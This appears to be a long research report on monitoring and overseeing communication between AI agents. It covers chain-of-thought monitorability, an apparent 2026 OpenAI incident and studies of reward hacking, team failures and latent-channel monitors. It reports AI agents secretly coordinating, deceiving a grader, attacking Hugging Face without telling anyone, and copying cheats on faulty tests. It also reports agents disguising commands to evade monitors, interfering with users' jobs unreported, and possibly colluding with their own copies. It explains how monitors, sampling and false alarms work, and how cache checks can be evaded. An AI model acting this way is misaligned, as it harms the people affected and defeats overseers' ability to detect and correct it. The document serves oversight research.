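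A model could also earn this reward by giving ordinary words private meanings, so that its reasoning predicted the answer but no person could tell how. To discourage this, the method penalises changes to the answers that follow from a given chain of thought. It doesn't use feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

With the shortened reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, the method recovered 56 per cent of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80 per cent of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24 per cent and kept 73 per cent. Anwar and colleagues also tried it on a small model that cheated on programming tasks and had learned not to mention this in its reasoning. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, and the monitor wrongly flagged only 3.9 per cent of honest solutions. When they rewarded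 only longer reasoning, the monitor caught just 3.9 per cent of the cheating, so length explains little of the gain.

Yan and Hewitt tried another way to repair reasoning, in which a language model looked at a range of answers and their rewards and inferred what the flawed reward favoured. They then added this description to the instructions during training. The models being trained began to discuss the real reward in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

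These results make the decline look less inevitable, but they come from open models much less capable than Astra. Even after the repair, the monitor missed most of the cheating by Anwar and colleagues' model. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without teaching models to hide their reasoning.

### Five conditions, applied to messages

Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring a chain of thought depends on five conditions, each of which matters only if the earlier ones hold. Their conditions are about reasoning, but each has a counterpart for messages between agents.

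| Condition | For a chain of thought | For messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| It exists and is necessary | The model has to write down its steps to do hard tasks | The agents have to use text to share what they know |
| It is readable | A person can follow the steps | A person who lacks the agents' shared background can follow the exchange |
| It is faithful | The text reflects the computation behind the answer | The text reflects what the sender knows and does |
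| A monitor catches harm | The monitor spots harmful plans in the reasoning | The monitor spots harm that may be spread over several messages |
| It adds to what actions show | The reasoning reveals more than the actions alone | The messages reveal more than the orders and payments alone |

The first condition may be easier to meet for messages than for reasoning. A model can reason internally instead of writing its reasoning out, and a firm that uses the model can't stop it. But if only the maintenance agent has the vibration readings, it has to send them to finance, and if it can send only text, whatever finance learns about the readings has to be in that text. The condition fails if the agents can also share KV caches or signal through the orders they place.

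Dividing work between agents could make it more readable. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2023 study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in which models split questions into parts and answered each part separately. Splitting the questions made the steps more transparent, but it worked mainly for questions that divide naturally. A single agent might settle the pump purchase without writing anything down, whereas three agents with separate files would have to send each other some information.

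Unfaithful reasoning, such as a justification the model constructs after it has settled on an answer, misleads an investigator about why the model acted, but an insincere message can still be useful evidence. If the maintenance agent exaggerates the wear on the pump, its message is still an accurate record of what the finance agent read. Messages may therefore explain the receiver's decision better than the sender's. To check whether the finance agent relied on the message, an investigator could change it, run the agent again and see whether the decision changes. Davies and Bearman describe tests of this kind for reasoning.

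Davies and Bearman propose measuring readability by having a language model score the reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), after people have checked that its scores match their own. They note that OpenAI's report on another case of agents' misconduct included plain-language versions of the agents' reasoning beside the original. Such translations help, but readers have to trust the translator. For messages, the scorer should see only what the overseer would see, because an exchange that is clear to someone who has read the agents' shared files may mean nothing to a manager who hasn't.

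The fourth condition is harder to meet when information is spread over several senders. Salahshour's extreme case showed that a monitor has to read conversations, not just single messages. The fifth condition can fail harmlessly, for example when an overseer can already work out each plant's needs from the two maintenance budgets.

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose about their models' reasoning. None of the three reports on all five conditions, but at least one company reports on each condition, so full reporting seems feasible. A firm could adapt the same measures to its own agents' messages. Scoring a sample of messages for readability every month would take little effort and provide the evidence about drift that is now missing.

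## What have AI agents done when they could coordinate freely?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had given these agents a manager, roles or rules for working together, so the incident is a rare chance to see how agents organise themselves.

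Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk and colleagues, three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They studied the records at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

### From a call for help to a hierarchy

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use a named flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent stuck on such a task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

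The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without using the flaws. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues about how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Like the agents in AI Village that searched for an invented contact list, they spent days acting on a false belief they shared.

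About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20 per cent on 9 July and had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that received an assignment often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents.

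The coordinator's advantages were its budget and the founder's notes. Differences in knowledge, Garicano's reason for a hierarchy, don't explain this one, since about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of the same research model. The coordinator's written reasoning suggests that it took charge to avoid "too many duplicate efforts". Copies of one model with similar tasks are especially likely to have the same idea at the same time, so they may need a coordinator more than a varied group does.

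The agents also had trouble keeping up with their messages. Within a day, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, and one agent set up a personal mailbox so that others could write to it separately. Nobody used the mailbox. Another agent, apparently unaware of this, had the same idea about five hours later, and this time others copied it. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically.

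The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, using the words HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". One team had agreed that only one agent, the owner, could write to a certain shared file. The file disappeared and the owner didn't respond. A teammate with a spare copy looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced that it would restore the file after a countdown, and did so when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later came back and thanked it. Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead.

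The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own chance of passing. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agents behaved more like a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, although their shared goal was not OpenAI's. Agency theory would instead predict that each agent protects its own score. The agents here may have cooperated partly because OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents.

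### What people knew, and when

People at OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents coordinating. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and that an internal team had seen one of them using a message board around the end of that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of ExploitGym agents using the same kind of board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. It reported that the board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response.

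The agents started new boards the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving access rights. Staff connected this with Hugging Face's announcement on 20 July, nine days after OpenAI's agents had broken in.

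None of the agents told anyone about the attack, and Basu reports that investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI. Many recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

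### Readable messages that nobody read

The incident gives the channel claim only limited support, because the agents wrote mostly in clipped English. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". PHASEONE referred to the program the agent had to break into, and ARV010841 was the flaw it had to use. "No consumer" meant that the rest of the program did not use the output of the faulty code, so the flaw was useless. A security specialist with the task description could work this out. Anyone else could at least see that an agent was asking other agents for help, when it should have had no way to reach them.

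Wijk and colleagues found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Other agents usually seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same model doing similar work. The files were harder to read than the messages because agents compressed most of them and posted them in hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators decoded about three quarters of the 5,855 files they identified. Still, a rule that agents must write to each other in plain English would not have exposed the board, which went unwatched because OpenAI ran the service for another purpose and didn't treat it as a communication channel.

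The attention claim doesn't explain the delay either, because nobody was trying to read what the agents posted. In the first six hours there were 1,953 messages, which one person could have read in five and a half hours at ten seconds each, and the first few would have been enough to raise the alarm. The volume became a problem only later, when investigators had to work out what had happened. The agents had posted a message or file about every six seconds, on average, for five days, and one person would need almost 200 hours to read them all at the same speed.

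The checkpoint claim fits better, though people still had checkpoints. They decided on 27 June to let a test continue and on 7 July to resume testing, and could have refused both times. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority but not real authority, because they didn't know what the agents were doing. The agents also created their own checkpoints, HOLD and VETO, which made work wait for consent, as the signature on the pump form does, but the consent came from other agents. The agent at the top of their hierarchy had a large budget and reported to nobody, whereas in an ordinary firm a question passed up the hierarchy eventually reaches a person.

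The board is evidence for the logging claim. Because the agents coordinated in text, they left a detailed record of who had asked whom to do what, more complete than the records most firms have of their employees' conversations. OpenAI copied this record on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

### What it took to reconstruct the incident

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free, and OpenAI also raised its usual limits on speed. Without OpenAI's cooperation, an outside investigator could not have obtained the records or paid for the computing.

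Wijk and colleagues published their report four weeks after agreeing its scope with OpenAI, while regulators took nearly five months to explain the flash crash. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, whereas the regulators had to interview traders about their reasons. But Wijk and colleagues asked narrower questions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

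The records had gaps. The researchers took 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some of those records were unreliable.

The AI analysts were a bigger problem. They produced more than a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and left out the most important findings. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent's attempt to slip a harmful change into Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent was being deceptive. Copies of the analysts' model had taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the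 analysts misled them on purpose, though they saw no sign of it. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no person could have read the material in six days.

### OpenAI's case for letting agents talk

OpenAI's report describes communication between agents as "not inherently problematic". OpenAI trains its models to divide large jobs among several agents and gives them an official tool for this. In July, however, the agents were supposed to be doing separate tasks, and they used a channel that nobody had provided.

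The distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI's own findings suggest that it is hard to teach. OpenAI believes that the models learned from practice with the official tool that collaboration is useful, then looked for other ways to collaborate when the tool was switched off. During one of the research model's training runs, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents weren't meant to have, increased sharply.

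OpenAI has since extended a monitoring system in which models read agents' reasoning and actions. It says the system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. This is believable, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they had found. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI made this assessment itself, after it knew what to look for, and did not report how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same week. The system also relies on models writing out their reasoning, which OpenAI's newer model, Astra, does less.

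The staff who received the alert in June understood that agents were using a message board and let them carry on. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. These rules might have made more difference in June than a better monitor, because the alert had already reached staff.

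Ordinary agents may also behave better than the agents in this incident did. OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, and many of the tasks were impossible. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions it uses in its coding product, models broke into systems outside their task less than 1 per cent as often. That result is preliminary and covers only one kind of misconduct.

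### Cheating that spreads

Controlled experiments are a better guide to why agents in groups misbehave than the July tests, which were unusual in many ways. One agent's reason for continuing the attack was "Peers doing it". *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how strong this influence is. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid registered the plans in advance. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code just to pass it.

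GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases with the sentence and in 4 of 68 without it. A manager could easily write such a sentence without meaning to permit cheating.

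Agents that see an accepted cheat learn both that the group tolerates it and how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only its label. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. So approval matters, but most agents still copied the cheat after learning that the auditors had rejected it.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, nearly always one marked as rejected. Cheating still spread because the rejected code stayed where other agents could see it. Removing that code might work better than labelling it, though Vaid didn't test this. Removal would also complicate the overseer's job, since the overseer would need to keep a copy of the removed code.

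Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no code carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. The overall share of cheats reached 30 per cent within a few rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but only 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test. In small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat if nobody objected, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a single warning.

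Cheating did not take over in every case. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

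### Problems that belonged to nobody

A group can also do harm when none of its members breaks a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 patients needed to meet the safety goal would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the software caught.

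The study compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the job among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. When the task was recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

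To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete software on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Programmers kept to their own parts, and some that saw a problem ignored it or left it to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

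The table shows how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing. A small remainder means these three behaviours explain most of the gain.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
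| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. With the lead but without the document, the team did about as well as a single agent on average, though less consistently across models than with both. The document, in which the manager set out safety requirements before dividing up the work, seems to have made each programmer more cautious, but it didn't lead to more testing.

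More communication was a less reliable remedy. The average gain from the group chat was not statistically significant, and requiring a reviewer to approve each part before it counted as finished didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to think about safety. Such checkpoints can fall short because every part of the software can pass review without anyone testing the whole.

Someone who read every message in the ordinary team would have seen a sensible division of labour and eight completed assignments, but would have missed the main problem, which was that nobody had tested the whole system. An overseer would learn more by asking who had run that test than by reading the messages. A named safety lead makes this easier because the overseer has one agent to ask and one set of tests to inspect.

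The same three behaviours accounted for the gap much less clearly in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, and they deliberately chose tasks on which earlier work had found that teams did worse.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead examines users who each have their own agent and compete for a shared resource. It compares this arrangement with a single coordinator serving everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models.

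In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator completed work worth 64 per cent of the best possible total. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

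Agents running GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking or telling anyone, between about four and seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an overseer who looked only at results might have judged them favorably. The agents didn't mention the interference in their messages, so an overseer would have needed a log of their actions to detect it.

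In another setting, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as wanting only a side dish. The agent that placed the final order was sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. But messages could arrive while an agent was busy, and by the time the agent ordered, the request had reached the text it was working from in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The group's order respected the request far less often when it was missing from that text.

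A person who read every message in those cases would have seen the request go out and might have concluded that the agent had ignored it. Although the messages were accurate and easy to read, the person would also have needed a log of what the agent had read, and when, to tell what it knew when it acted. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases that had failed, this time blocking the order until the agent had read all its waiting messages. With this check, Opus 5 teams respected the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in a plain rerun. Letting only a designated lead place the order brought almost no improvement, although a lead had helped considerably with the computing budget.

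Direct messaging did not always help. In a simulated clinic, agents tried to book urgent patients into a full calendar. All of them could read and write notes on patients' records, and in some teams they could also message each other directly. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without direct messages and in about 70 per cent with them. Agents often failed to act on facts they already had. Among patients whose details arrived over several calls and whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80 per cent of cases. Clearer instructions, mainly to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering them something else, raised the success rate to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent.

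## Can machine monitoring keep up with the traffic?

The logging claim is that models can cheaply read the messages people have no time for. OpenAI's agents exchanged about 70,000 messages in July 2026. If a person needs a minute to read and understand each one, reading them all would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. If a message averages 200 tokens and a model costs a dollar per million tokens read, the model can read them all for $14. It can do so as they arrive, without the fading attention of a human reader.

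This is the best reply to the attention claim, and it should hold as traffic grows. When token prices fall, monitoring gets cheaper in the same proportion as the agents' own work, so it should stay a roughly constant share of a firm's computing bill. However, the $14 covers only the messages. A monitor that reads "Same as pump 2" also needs the earlier exchange about pump 2. The July investigation used $400,000 of computing because its AI analysts read the agents' full transcripts.

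### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full record of an agent's task, including what the agent saw, its chain of thought and its tool calls. It covered about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic. It rated the severity of any misconduct, and the system passed the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Some agents had disguised commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get round restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet.

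Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of these records, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. Two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents, reviewed the alerts. They received about seven alerts a day, or at most one for every 20,000 records, which was few enough for a small group to review each one properly.

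Reviewers still had to decide what an alert meant. In one case, an automated script sent a model hundreds of requests for the time, and the model began to reply with instructions that would have done damage if followed. OpenAI attributed this to confusion. Some outside readers thought the model was trying to make the questions stop.

It is harder to tell how much the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. The 99.9 per cent figure also covers only traffic that OpenAI already knew about. The agents in the July test were outside the monitoring system, and OpenAI extended it to such agents only afterwards. The monitor also checked actions after the agents had taken them, though SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster monitor could eventually check them beforehand.

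### Samples and false alarms

Instead of monitoring everything, a firm could have a person read a random 1 per cent of the messages, which would take about 12 hours for 70,000 messages. If evidence of a problem appears in only one message, the reader has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. If it appears in 100 messages, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and with about 230 messages the chance rises to 90 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal agents' habits, such as exaggerating wear on pumps, but will usually miss a single harmful order.

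A monitor that reads everything has a different problem because most of its alerts may be false. Suppose agents send a million messages a day, of which ten are harmful. If the monitor detects 80 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it raises about 1,008 alerts, of which only 8 are real. The table shows how many people would be needed to review the alerts, at ten minutes each and working eight-hour days, if harmful messages grow in line with traffic.

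| Messages a day | False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,008 | 8 | 21 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 108 | 8 | 2 to 3 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,080 | 80 | 210 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 1,080 | 80 | 22 to 23 |

If traffic grows tenfold, the false-alarm rate has to fall by about 90% to keep the number of reviewers the same. A firm can always reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more harmful messages. OpenAI's seven alerts a day could therefore mean that its monitor is accurate, that its agents rarely misbehave, or that the threshold for an alert is high.

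### When monitors make the same mistakes

A second model could check the alerts before a person sees them. If it has the same error rates as the first model but makes unrelated mistakes, it will confirm about six of the eight real alerts and one of the 1,000 false ones. A person could review these in a little over an hour. But if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first model, it will confirm all 1,008 alerts. If it repeats half of the first model's false alerts, about 500 false alerts will remain.

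Monitors also miss more harmful messages when they make the same mistakes. Two models that each read every message and each miss 20 per cent of the harmful ones will together miss only 4 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 per cent if their mistakes are identical.

The most worrying case is a monitor that makes the same mistakes as the agents it monitors, as a copy of the same model would. A copy could also deliberately fail to report another copy. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility in March and said it ran several monitors, including older models, on each record. This probably helps, although older models may be less capable.

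Monitors should also reach their verdicts separately, because five monitors that have read one another's comments may be little better than one. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents that communicated came to agree with one another, and a method based on counting votes wrongly treated their agreement as evidence.

### What a summary leaves out

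Monitors also write summaries, which can mislead even when everything in them is true. "Maintenance reported wear, and purchasing replaced pump 4 within budget" may be accurate, but it leaves out that the finance agent asked whether a repair would do and got no answer. Because the question went unanswered, it had no effect on the order, and a model summarising how the order came about could easily omit it.

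A half-page summary of 10,000 messages of 150 words each contains roughly one word for every 6,000 in the originals. The manager can't tell from the summary what is missing. Links from each statement to the messages behind it would let the manager check what the summary includes, but to find omissions, somebody has to compare a sample of summaries with the original messages. This is more likely to reveal recurring omissions than a single important one.

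### Paying people to check work that is nearly always right

People have to review at least some of what monitors flag, and better AI can make these reviewers harder to motivate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, which the school's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains. When errors are rare, reviewers have to put effort into checking work that is almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply.

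Suppose a careful check catches any error but takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. The firm pays the reviewer a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. If the AI gets one item in ten wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI gets one item in 1,000 wrong, the bonus has to be at least $1,000, and the firm pays it for nearly every item, whether or not the reviewer checked.

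Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the necessary payment rises without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. With a fixed bonus, the payment grows in proportion to 1/p, though more elaborate schemes might slow that growth.

Their solution is to plant errors. If the firm puts a known error into 2 per cent of items and pays $50 for each one a reviewer catches, a careful check earns the reviewer $1 on average, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The planted errors have to look like real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that people have corrected. The firm also has to make sure that nobody acts on a planted error, for instance by ordering the wrong pump.

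These results assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort. Many people also take pride in their work or fear being blamed for an accident, although Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. People who review alerts face the same problem. In the example with 1,008 alerts, a reviewer who dismissed every one without reading it would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

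Knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong helps people oversee it. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that firms are better off with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than with AI that is equally reliable at everything. Ao and colleagues' rule, which sends people only the riskier decisions, has a similar advantage because reviewers find errors more often.

Reviewers may also lose the skill to recognise errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns from the AI's failures and gets out of practice when the AI does the work. To keep their skill, workers have to stay actively involved in at least γ/(φπ + γ) of cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast failures build skill and γ is how fast skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, that share is 91 per cent when the AI fails in one case out of ten, and 99 per cent when it fails in one out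 of 100. Workers may also learn from checking correct results, which lowers these figures, but the required share still rises as AI improves unless they learn as much from a correct result as from a failure. A firm that kept people this involved would lose much of the benefit of using AI, so occasional practice on old or planted cases may be more realistic.

### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

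Motivated experts can struggle to oversee agents too. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed biologists and computer scientists who test how well agents do ordinary laboratory work. They distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering the agent before it starts.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer was close enough to pass the test. When the researchers checked its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An audit of the answer alone would have missed the shortcut, which could have produced a wrong answer with other flies.

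Auditing the full record takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Anyone who knew the birthplaces could have checked the answer in less time than it takes to read the log.

Live monitoring adds time pressure, so Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few well-chosen signs of trouble instead of everything the agent does. The lead researcher showed them one such sign. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so two lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. But the graph can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame, an easy mistake because some programming languages count from zero and others from one. The team examined completed runs, so the example suggests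 what a live monitor could display, but not whether people would react in time.

Steering can prevent some errors, but users have to anticipate them. The team debated how much of the method to put in an agent's instructions. An agent given short instructions had to make more assumptions and did slightly worse in one small experiment, but one given detailed instructions used more tokens and relied on scientists to do part of the thinking beforehand. The fieldwork comes from one laboratory and doesn't measure how often errors go unnoticed. It shows that experts may need to know the proper method, as well as the right answer, to judge an agent's work.

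### Can a monitor read latent messages?

A monitor that reads text can't read a KV cache, but researchers have trained other monitors that can. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen3-4B read invented private facts, publish a statement based on them, and send its cache to another copy. A small network then used the cache to answer questions about the facts and raised an alarm if its answers didn't fit the statement. When the researchers swapped the cache for one in which a fact was different, the network detected 93.1 per cent of the swaps at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 83.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

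For a small model and artificial facts, that is a good result. But with a million messages a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alarms. The method also needs questions chosen in advance and a public statement to compare with the cache. It works from a compressed version of the cache, so it can't detect changes that the compression removes. When the researchers adjusted caches to get past the check, about 70 per cent of their attempts changed the receiver's answer without setting off an alarm. The method is therefore better suited to catching accidents than deliberate deception.

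Other researchers want to turn internal states into ordinary English, so that nobody has to choose the questions beforehand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. If the second model succeeds, the description must contain a lot of information about the state. But in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) points out that the two models could give ordinary words private meanings and still succeed.

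Denamganaï tested whether such descriptions help a monitor distinguish a true account of a conversation from false ones that differ in one or two details. On a scale where 0 is the score with mismatched evidence and 100 is perfect, a language model that read the descriptions scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversations themselves, it scored between 92 and 100. Monitors were much better at identifying which conversation a description came from. A manager with such a tool might learn that two agents had discussed pump 4, but not whether they had decided to repair or replace it. Each description covered a single internal state, and a cache contains far more, so decoding whole messages might work better.

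Simpler tools may be more reliable if a firm knows what it is looking for. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared small models, based on Llama-3.2-1B, that reasoned either in text or in internal states, and tested whether monitors could detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. A classifier that read the model's internal states was the most consistent monitor for both kinds of reasoning. Monitoring success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. However, training the classifier required labelled examples of the behaviour, which a firm won't have for misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

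Some safeguards check where a cache came from without reading it. In Brito and Baquero (2026), *When Latent Agents Lie*, agents that mainly ran on Qwen3-4B sent a short text with each cache. A verifier that read only the text missed changes to the cache. When the researchers added a digital signature to each cache, the system accepted all 774 untouched caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. A signature proves that the cache hasn't changed since the sender signed it, but a faulty or dishonest sender can still sign a harmful cache.

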